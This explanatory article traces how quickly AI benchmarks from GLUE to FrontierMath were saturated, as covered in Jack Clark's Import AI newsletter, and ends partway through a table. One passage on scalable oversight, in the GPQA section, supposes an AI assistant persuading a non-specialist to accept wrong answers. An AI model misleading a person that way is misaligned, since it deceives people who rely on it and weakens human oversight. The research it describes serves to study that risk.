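# Import AI on AI benchmarks and how fast they were saturated, 2018 to 2025

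## The newsletter, its author and how AI benchmarks work

*Import AI* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since August 2016. Many of its items concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. From 2018 onwards Clark covered the launch of many prominent benchmarks, beginning with GLUE, a test of how well software handles English sentences. In several cases he soon wrote about the same test again because the best models had mastered it. His back issues therefore record how quickly AI systems mastered these tests and what he thought of the pace at the time.

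### Import AI

Clark's *Import AI* began on 1 August 2016 as a list of links with a sentence or two of comment on each. One item in the first issue covered a test from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of questions about pronouns. For example, Joan thanks Susan for the help "she had given", and the system must work out which woman gave the help.

Issue 230 came out on 4 January 2021, 231 weeks after the first, so Clark had published almost weekly until then. He has published slightly less often since, and issue 458 appeared in 2026. The audience has grown. *About*, the biography on Clark's website, gives 70,000 readers a week, while the more recent *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives more than 100,000.

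By 2018 the entries in *Import AI* followed a set format. In his entry on GLUE of 23 April 2018, Clark put a one-line explanation under the headline, then summarized who had built the test and what it contained. He followed this with short labelled paragraphs on the hardest questions and the first results, a paragraph headed "Why it matters", and a link to the paper. By *Import AI 230* the heading had become "Why this matters", which it has mostly remained. Issues usually close with a short piece of science fiction. In *Import AI 458*, Clark calls the newsletter his main hobby and says he reads a paper until he feels he understands it, then writes a summary and a note on its importance.

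The scores in an entry's summary come from the researchers who ran the test or from a public ranking, and anyone can check them. The other half of the entry, "Why this matters", is Clark's own judgement, as is the choice of which papers to cover.

### Clark's posts and his interest in the scores

Clark came to AI from journalism. He covered distributed computing for The Register, a technology news site, and then went to Bloomberg, where he was, by his own description, "the world's only neural network reporter". When the newsletter was three weeks old, he told readers in *Import AI* (2016) that he had joined OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, as its Strategy and Communications Director, and would keep writing in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director and was open about the connection. The GLUE issue has a section called "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", where he reports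 testifying to a committee of the US Congress, partly on the need to measure AI progress.

Clark left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and announced it in the issue of 4 January 2021, saying only that he would work on something new with colleagues. This was Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of funding and described a team whose members had earlier worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Clark was Anthropic's head of policy until March 2026, when the company made him Head of Public Benefit and put him in charge of the Anthropic Institute, its group that studies AI's effects on society.

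Alongside both jobs, he worked on the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that tracks progress in AI. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018) lists him on its first steering committee and dates the first report to December 2017. Clark says he got involved because he had already made the graphs the academics were planning, using a spreadsheet of scores on Atari games, image recognition and machine translation. He became co-chair, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) names him as co-director with Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. His involvement ended in 2024.

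From 2018 to 2025, Clark worked for companies whose models these benchmarks rank. He covered the launches of the earlier tests as an employee of OpenAI and those of the later ones as a co-founder of Anthropic. Scores matter commercially to both firms. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 model reports released since 2022 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers. Clark also shares in the control of Anthropic. Under the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders.

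Anthropic describes the belief that AI development is accelerating as one of its core convictions, and Clark has repeatedly drawn a similar conclusion from benchmarks. He may well be right, and he held this view before Anthropic existed. But he is not a disinterested party, so his interpretation of a fast-rising score should carry less weight than the score itself.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark has a test set, a list of questions or tasks that each have a correct answer or some other means of judging the response. Every participant runs a model on the same list, and a scoring rule turns the responses into a number. For multiple-choice questions, the number is usually accuracy, the percentage the model gets right. For programming tasks, it may be the percentage of programs that pass a set of automatic checks. Some benchmarks combine several tests, and their headline score is an average.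 Many have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score, and developers compete to top it.

A score of 70% can't be interpreted unless one knows at least what a person would score and what score blind guessing would give.

The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Paid volunteers from the internet, students and specialists in the subject can produce very different baselines for one test, and so can the same people with more time or access to a search engine. A claim that a model has "beaten humans" therefore depends on which people were tested and under what conditions. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their analysis because these are often missing or inconsistently measured.

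The chance level is the average score that random guessing would get. It is 25% for questions with four options and 50% for questions with two, such as the one about Joan and Susan. It is close to zero when a model has to write out its own answer, such as a large number or a formula. Random guessing can also score above the chance level by luck. On a four-option test of 400 questions, it gives 100 correct answers on average, but 108 (27%) would not be unusual, so a model that scores 27% may not have shown any ability.

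Because of the chance level, raw scores flatter weak models. A simple correction subtracts the marks that guessing would earn and expresses the rest as a share of the distance from guessing to human performance:

progress above chance = (score − chance) / (human baseline − chance)

On a hypothetical test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. If a group of experts scores 85%, the gap between chance and the experts is 60 points. A model that scores 40% has nearly half the experts' raw score but is only 15 points above chance, which is 25% of the gap. A second model that scores 70% a year later is 45 points above chance, or 75% of the gap. That is three times the first model's progress above chance, though the raw score has less than doubled.

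The result depends on the accuracy of the baseline. If a more careful study found that experts score 95% on the invented test, the second model's result would drop from 75% to 64% (45/70) without any change in its answers. The formula also ignores difficulty. The questions that a model still gets wrong are likely to be the hardest ones, so the last quarter of the distance may take longer than the first three quarters. A benchmark that averages several kinds of task has no single chance level, so the formula can't be applied to it directly.

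Headroom is the gap between the best current score and either the human baseline or the ceiling, which is the highest score a system could legitimately reach. On the invented test, the second model leaves 15 points of headroom below the experts. It is also 30 points below a perfect score, but the ceiling is rarely 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. If the test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 40 of them, a system that answers every question correctly will score 96%. A score above that ceiling would be suspicious, because the system would have to match the key's errors, whether by luck, by reproducing the question writers' misconceptions, or because its training data included the key.

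Such defects are common. Akhtar and colleagues looked at 60 widely used text benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40. They counted wrong answers, ambiguous questions, leaked test data and several other faults as quality problems. Automatic checks can fail in the same way as answer keys. Akhtar and colleagues cite an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

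### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar and colleagues require both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that they be approaching the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. A test on which every leading model is stuck at 30% has stagnated, and a new kind of model may yet make it useful again. Saturation is also different from reaching the human baseline. Models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another, so the test can still rank them.

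A test set is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a model that scores s on n questions. If the best model on a 1,000-question test scores 91% and the fifth-best scores 90%, each score has a standard error of a little under one percentage point, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.3 points. By the usual 95% standard, the gap would have to exceed about 2.6 points before anyone could call the first model better, so a one-point lead is weak evidence.

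Akhtar and colleagues turned this reasoning into an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which is near 0 when the scores are clearly apart and near 1 when they are close together. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. The proportion with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

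"Nearly half" is a rough figure, however. To keep very large tests from dominating, the index uses the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as having about 32. The one-point gap above gives an index of 0.98 this way, but only a moderate 0.56 with the true number of questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used the true numbers, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which progress has stagnated can look saturated. It is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others than of how many are saturated.

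A sound test can become saturated simply because models can now do the task. But scores can also bunch near the top for other reasons.

### Contamination

One of these is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can easily include a benchmark published online or web pages that discuss it, even if nobody tried to cheat. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, and its score will overstate its ability on new questions of the same kind. Outsiders can seldom check for contamination because most leading developers do not publish their training data.

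Private benchmarks keep their questions or answers secret, which is the obvious defence against leaks. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and conclude that secrecy alone does not keep a test useful. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much either way, and a secret test could also saturate simply because models had improved. It seems more plausible, as they also suggest, that developers who aim at the same fixed test for years will get better at that test in particular, even if none of its questions leak.

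## GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, 2018 to early 2021

### GLUE, April 2018

In early 2018, most software that processed language did a single job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind wanted a test that would reward more general models. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets of English sentences into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation.

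In one task, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is favourable. In three more, it judges how close two sentences or questions are in meaning. The other four mostly test entailment, or whether the truth of one sentence follows from another. They include a version of the Winograd pronoun puzzles from Clark's first issue. The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores, so the pronoun task, with 146 test questions, counts as much as a task with 391,000.

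GLUE also has a diagnostic set of 1,100 difficult examples, which do not count towards the score. In one, the model must decide whether "I have never seen a hummingbird" follows from "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". It does not, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers, six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of these examples, while the best model scored 0.28. Models also did poorly on the main tasks, where the best average was 70.0. On the pronoun task, no model beat the 65.1% earned by always choosing the more common answer.

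On 23 April 2018, Clark reported that none of the first models generalized well. He expected the diagnostic set to help researchers find their models' stupider mistakes and the benchmark as a whole to speed up research. He wrote that a repeated pattern in science is that "shared evaluation criteria and competitions drive progress" by drawing attention to neglected problems.

### How models passed GLUE's human baseline

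The largest single advance came later in 2018 with Google's BERT. Google first trained BERT on a huge quantity of ordinary text, hiding about 15% of the words and having the model predict them from the rest, which required no human labels. Developers then fine-tuned BERT, or trained it further, on the examples supplied with each GLUE task. This second stage could be short because the model had already learned a good deal about English in the first. BERT scored 80.5, about ten points above the best model at GLUE's launch.

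GLUE had no human baseline for its main score until Nangia and Bowman published *Human vs. Muppet* in 2019. They hired crowdworkers, who saw 20 practice examples for each task and then labelled up to 500 test questions. The majority vote of five workers scored 87.1. As of 24 May 2019, the best model, a Microsoft system built on BERT, had scored 83.9.

The pronoun task more than accounts for that 3.2-point gap. People scored 95.9 on it and the model was still at 65.1, a difference worth 3.4 points in an average of nine tasks. Across the other eight, the model was already very slightly ahead of the crowdworkers. In one of the pronoun puzzles, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to work out who "they" are. Microsoft's team raised the task score to 89.0 with a new method that compared the pronoun with each candidate for similarity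 of meaning. On 6 June 2019, a little over 13 months after Clark's entry, Microsoft passed the human baseline with an average of 87.6. Two more models had reached 88.4 and 88.5 by July, according to *RoBERTa* (2019).

As Clark expected, a public ranking concentrated effort, but some of that effort went into raising scores on the ranking itself. The new pronoun method alone added about 2.7 points to Microsoft's average, and that gain is weaker evidence of general language ability than BERT's earlier gains across many tasks. The best result on the diagnostic set was still 0.42 in July 2019, roughly half the human score.

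The comparison with people was also uneven, because the crowdworkers had 20 examples per task and BERT had up to 393,000. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its average fell to 68.5. They call their human baseline conservative, and it probably is. On the questions where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5.

### SuperGLUE, April 2019

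GLUE's makers replaced it with SuperGLUE before a model had passed the baseline. On 22 April 2019, six weeks before Microsoft's record, Clark reported in *Import AI 143* that they had been forced to "toss out" the year-old benchmark because progress had been faster than expected.

To find harder tasks, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, asked other researchers for proposals and received about 30. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and that BERT could not yet do well. Three of their choices give an idea of the level:

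- Choice of Plausible Alternatives tests cause and effect. Given that "my body cast a shadow over the grass", the system must say whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut.
- Word-in-Context tests whether a word has the same sense in two places. "Board" does not in "room and board" and "he nailed boards across the windows".
- Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension requires the system to combine facts. In one story, a friend of Susan's is too sick to come to her party, and later all five invited friends turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered.

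Clark listed seven tasks, but the final version of the paper has eight, so he was evidently describing an early version. Six tasks are the same in both, including two carried over from GLUE, one on entailment and the other on the pronoun puzzles. The final version drops a dataset of ambiguous "he" and "she" pronouns and adds BoolQ, made of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, and ReCoRD, in which the system fills in a missing name in a news story.

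Unlike GLUE, SuperGLUE had a human baseline from the start. Humans scored 89.8, compared with 71.5 for the best version of BERT that Wang and colleagues tested and 47.1 for always giving the most common answer. The widest gap between humans and BERT was again on the pronoun puzzles, at 35 points. Wang and colleagues thought the gaps would be hard to close, and Clark reported their view that SuperGLUE would take a while to solve.

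He argued that good benchmarks are among the best tools for judging AI progress, so when progress makes them obsolete quickly, "it suggests that the field is developing quickly". That is a fair inference, and a more modest one than saying that machines now understood English, but it depends on how much headroom a benchmark has at the start. The first models tested on GLUE were only 17 points below a fairly undemanding human baseline, so the benchmark's early retirement was partly a result of its design. SuperGLUE's questions were harder, but it started with about the same headroom, 18 points.

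### MMLU, September 2020

By the following year, Clark thought SuperGLUE was losing its relevance too. In *Import AI 214*, on 14 September 2020, he wrote under the headline "Language models have got so good they've broken our benchmarks" that language models had developed faster than the tests for them. The entry introduced Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a test of academic and professional knowledge from the University of California, Berkeley and three other universities.

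Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, describe 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered them by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. A fairly easy one asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. (The answer is 76.)

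MMLU differs from GLUE and SuperGLUE in testing method as well as subject matter. The earlier benchmarks come with training examples for each task, on which developers fine-tuned their models. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had already learned from its general training, so they gave it at most five worked examples in the prompt before each question. Under these rules, developers could no longer raise a low score by training on thousands of similar items.

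On MMLU, three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%, and crowdworkers without special knowledge scored 34.5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance on MMLU at about 89.8%, the same as SuperGLUE's human baseline. No group of experts took the test. The estimate uses the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where an exam publishes one (about 87% for the medical questions) and "an educated guess" elsewhere. It therefore describes 57 specialists, each working in their own subject, and could easily be off by a few points.

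GPT-3's raw score is almost half the experts'. The above-chance formula gives a less flattering result:

(43.9 − 25) / (89.8 − 25) = 18.9 / 64.8 ≈ 29%

By the same calculation, the crowdworkers had covered 15% of the distance from guessing to expertise. Clark's subheading, "Quite smart for a machine, quite dumb for a human", fits the comparison with experts better than the comparison with crowdworkers, since GPT-3 was well ahead of ordinary people on this test. Its scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and it did worst on subjects that involve calculation. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted it, GPT-3 completed the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

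Clark wrote in his entry that GPT-3 did markedly better than other systems, including UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. He listed UnifiedQA at 38.5%, but the paper's later version lists it at 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, five points above GPT-3, so size was evidently not the only way to improve.

### SuperGLUE "solved", January 2021

Clark returned to SuperGLUE on 4 January 2021, about 20 months after its launch, with the headline "SuperGLUE solved (uh oh!)". Google's T5, a 2019 model, had already scored 89.3, within half a point of the human baseline. Clark reported that Microsoft then briefly took first place with 89.9, and that Google overtook it in the last days of 2020 with 90. Google's entry, T5 + Meena, combined T5 with technology from its chatbot Meena. Two days after the newsletter came out, Microsoft retook first place with 90.3, this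 time with an ensemble, which pools the answers of several models.

Microsoft's model was DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT. Most earlier models of this kind use a single list of numbers to represent both a word and its place in the sentence. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used separate lists for content and position, and the model uses both to calculate how strongly two words are related. "Deep" and "learning", for example, are more closely related when they are side by side. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters and T5 had 11 billion, so Microsoft's gain came from better design and training rather than size.

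The margins over the human baseline were tiny. The pronoun task in SuperGLUE has 146 test questions and makes up an eighth of the score, so one more correct answer there raises the average by almost 0.09 points, which is about the size of Microsoft's first lead over people (0.1 points). It would be more accurate to say the best models matched the crowdworkers on average. Zhang and colleagues, in the AI Index report that Clark co-directed, pointed out that the average did not show models beating people on every task. Microsoft itself wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding.

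Clark wrote that high scores on such varied tasks indicated "a decent amount of generality", but the benchmark had lasted less than two years. He asked, "If we've saturated the benchmark, how do we know what additional progress means?" Samuel Bowman of New York University, who had helped to build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, told VentureBeat for *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect much further progress, and no successor was on the way. Clark asked for new and harder tests and mentioned one candidate, Dynabench, but not MMLU, which he had covered less than four months earlier.

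### MMLU from 2021 to saturation

MMLU filled much of the gap. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls it the dominant general benchmark through 2023. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, which is 95% of the way from the random-guessing score to the estimated expert score. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the first score above the expert estimate.

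Google's figure depended heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time that testers give a model. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, report that Google had Gemini write out its reasoning and used a special procedure to choose the final answer. With the usual five examples and a direct answer, the same model scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Mai and Liang also ran 25 models themselves, with prompts as uniform as they could make them. GPT-4's score fell from 86.4% to 82.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 86.8% to 84.6%. With some 14,000 questions, the standard error of such scores is only about 0.3 points, so test conditions affected them far more than chance did. December 2023 is the earliest date for the crossing, and a stricter test would put it later.

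The table compares the three benchmarks, counting from Clark's entry on each.

| Benchmark | Clark's entry | Best score then | Human baseline | First score above it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 87.6, June 2019 | 13 months |
| SuperGLUE | April 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 89.9, December 2020 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 | 89.8 (estimate) | 90.0, December 2023 | 39 months |

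MMLU lasted longest, but its scores also started furthest from the human baseline. The best score on each of the three tests rose by roughly one point a month. The similarity may be a coincidence, since a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another, but there is no sign in these figures that MMLU lasted longer because progress had slowed.

Beyond the expert estimate, errors in the answer key limited scores. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, and estimated from this that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. These include wrong answers in the key, questions with no correct option or more than one, and unclear wording. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is not provided. Virology had the most errors, with 57 of its 100 rechecked questions affected. When Gema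 and colleagues left out the faulty virology questions, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first.

They also found that in law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. They suggest that the models may have memorized the answer key, a form of contamination, which is possible because the questions came from public websites. But a model could match the key on many of the faulty questions without having memorized it. The law questions, for example, often fail to mention that they are about US law, and a model that assumes US law applies will get them right.

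If every faulty question were unanswerable, the ceiling would be about 93.5%. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because a model can match the answer key on some of the faulty questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a similar ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to the record scores up to December 2025, which levels off at 94%. That estimate is rough, because it rests on seven records and a straight line fits them almost as well.

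A model that scores above 90% on MMLU has little left to gain. By August 2026 several had passed that mark, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported an MMLU score. Developers can have other reasons for leaving out a result, such as cost or marketing, but recent reports on leading models tend to use harder tests, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

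## GPQA and FrontierMath, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, public exam questions like those in MMLU were becoming less useful as a test, because of contamination and because GPT-4 could already answer most of them. Crowdworkers were unlikely to write harder ones, since a person who can't answer a question can't easily tell whether the answer key is right. Some researchers therefore paid specialists to write original questions and check each other's work.

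### GPQA, November 2023

*GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) describes 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, and "Google-proof" means that searching the web is little help.

A specialist wrote each question, with four options and an explanation of the right answer. A second specialist in the same field answered it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried to answer it, with no time limit and free use of the web.

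The specialists, who had or were studying for PhDs in the subject, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognized. The non-specialists spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34%, nine points better than guessing. The best system tested in *GPQA* used GPT-4 and got 39%. If the specialists' 74% is the human baseline, GPT-4 had closed 29% of the gap between guessing and expert performance, the same share that GPT-3 had closed on MMLU three years earlier.

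Besides a harder exam, Rein and Bowman wanted a way to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. If a future system proposes an answer to an open question in chemistry, nobody can look the answer up, and the person judging it may understand less than the system does. GPQA lets researchers rehearse this situation with questions whose answers are known. They can give a non-specialist an AI assistant and see whether the pair come closer to the specialists' score of 65%, or whether the assistant persuades the person to accept wrong answers.

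However, developers mostly used GPQA to compare models. They usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both checking specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. In September 2024, ten months after GPQA came out, OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, passed the human baseline on this subset. It scored 78%, while PhD-level scholars tested by OpenAI scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. In physics, o1 scored 93%. Three months later, OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 88%, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*.

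GPQA Diamond was saturated by October 2026 at the latest. That month, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4% in Epoch AI's test, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. This is the top score in LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a public ranking. By the standard-error rule, another model would need to answer at least 197 questions correctly to count as clearly better.

### FrontierMath, November 2024

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, launched a much harder test on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped create. The contributors included professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (the leading contest for school pupils) and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A typical problem takes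 a specialist hours or days.

Each FrontierMath problem has one definite answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, and a program checks whether the submitted answer matches it. In one published sample, the solver has to construct a degree-19 polynomial with certain properties and give its value at 19, a 25-digit number. The problems are not multiple-choice, and Besiroglu and colleagues aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing any answer, so the chance level is close to zero and raw scores need no correction. However, the program checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the mark with reasoning that no mathematician would accept as a proof, although reviewers tried to remove problems with obvious shortcuts.

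Epoch AI tested six models on FrontierMath, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models could write Python programs, run them and revise their approach, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. The best models at the time scored over 90% on two older mathematics benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH.

### Clark's entry and forecast

On 11 November, three days after the launch, Clark asked in *Import AI 391* whether 60 very talented mathematicians could make a benchmark that "withstands AI progress". He compared FrontierMath to a basketball trial designed by Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, which would be necessary only if AI systems played so well that nobody else could judge them. He wrote that AI systems had "obliterated" school-level tests, had broadly solved undergraduate tests, and were about to win an Olympiad gold medal. (OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced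 gold-level scores in July 2025.) He guessed that fewer than 1% of his readers would know where to begin on the sample problems.

Clark also quoted Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, who called the problems extremely challenging and expected them to resist AI for "several years at least". Tao and Evan Chen, an Olympiad coach, thought experts working with AI might be able to tackle such problems within about three years, much sooner than AI alone.

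The Fields medallists were commenting on the harder part of the benchmark, because Epoch AI had shown them research-level problems. Elliot Glazer later explained that about a quarter of FrontierMath was at olympiad or undergraduate level, half was at graduate level, and only the last quarter resembled early research. Epoch AI now calls these Tiers 1, 2 and 3. A model could therefore score 25% without solving any problems of the kind that impressed Tao.

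Clark was wary of the medallists' confidence. He wrote that many people who had built "hard" benchmarks had been shocked by how fast models improved on them, and gave BIG-bench, MMLU, MATH and GPQA as examples. MMLU was close to its ceiling by then, and o1 had passed GPQA's human baseline two months earlier.

BIG-bench was a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks from several hundred researchers, many of whom chose tasks they thought language models could not do. Later that year, another team picked out 23 tasks on which models still trailed the average human tester. When the team had the models write out their reasoning step by step, the best one outscored the average tester on 17 of the 23.

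MATH, released in 2021, consists of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7%. A few people were also tested, including a three-time Olympiad gold medallist, who scored 90%. The best models had passed 90% by the time FrontierMath appeared.

Clark ended by predicting that an AI system "working on its own" would score 80% on FrontierMath by 2028. He suggested that this might count as artificial general intelligence, or might just reveal something else that machines lacked. In January 2024, he had picked the same threshold for REBUS, a set of 333 picture puzzles on which the best model scored 24%. He proposed looking again when models passed 80% and asking how general they seemed.

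### o3 and OpenAI's access to the problems

On 20 December 2024, less than six weeks after Clark's entry, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, noted in *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* that o3 still scored only 72% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks. He said far more people could beat that score than could get 25% on FrontierMath.

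Clark took o3 as proof that progress had not stalled. He wrote in his newsletter that "basically no one is pricing in just how drastic the progress will be", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder*. He also warned about cost. The most demanding version of o3 used about 170 times as much computing power as the basic one.

Few people knew when Clark wrote his entry that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was setting aside as a check. Epoch AI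 could test any company's models but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's consent. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

A company with access to the solutions could inflate a model's score by training on them or by using them to see which changes to the model or its tools raised the result. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a partial test of this for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, based on the withheld solutions. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. On Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Large-scale memorization should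 have produced higher scores on the material available to OpenAI in both sets. But only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 and 20 problems in Tier 4 were withheld from OpenAI, so the test could miss a modest advantage, and it is not direct evidence about o3.

### Two scores for o3-mini

The score of a smaller model, o3-mini, depended heavily on who ran the test. OpenAI reported 32% at the end of January 2025, while Epoch AI got 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or given the model more computing time. OpenAI had also used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one with 290.

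If the later version contained all of the earlier one, the extra questions can't explain the whole gap. A model that solves 32% of 180 problems solves about 58. Even if it failed all 110 added problems, it would score 20% on the larger set, nearly twice what Epoch AI found. Most of the difference therefore probably came from elicitation.

The same caution applies to o3. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. That version differed from the one OpenAI had announced the previous December, and so did the test conditions. The 25% was probably a fair account of what OpenAI could achieve with a great deal of computing power, but customers did not get a model that performed that well in ordinary use.

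### Errors in the problems

FrontierMath had a more basic defect, which was errors in the problems themselves. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. A full audit later found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected second version on 12 June 2026.

According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, leaving 295. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. Having experts write the problems made them hard but did not prevent errors. Few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, and a mistake anywhere in the working can make the official answer wrong.

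All scores rose on the corrected version, so the original scores had understated what models could do. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, and Epoch AI's Greg Burnham judged that less than 70% was within their reach. On the original Tiers 1–3, only 172 of the 300 problems, also 57%, needed no correction. The match is probably a coincidence, since some faulty problems may still have had a usable answer and models are unlikely to have solved every sound one by then. But errors in the answer key probably explain part of what looked like a limit on the models, and they may have made a score of 80% impossible on the original set.

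### The scores of 2026

Before the audit, progress on Tier 4 started slowly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, or six of the 48 problems in use. GPT-5.4 Pro later raised the record to 38% and set a record of 50% on the original Tiers 1–3.

Scores were much higher on the corrected problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. The corrections explain only some of the rise, since Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 earlier in the year.

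In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, or one missed problem. Its lead over Fable 5 was about four problems, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tier 4 had little left to measure about a year after Epoch AI introduced it.

| Date | Model | Tester | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Epoch AI | Original | Under 2% | – |
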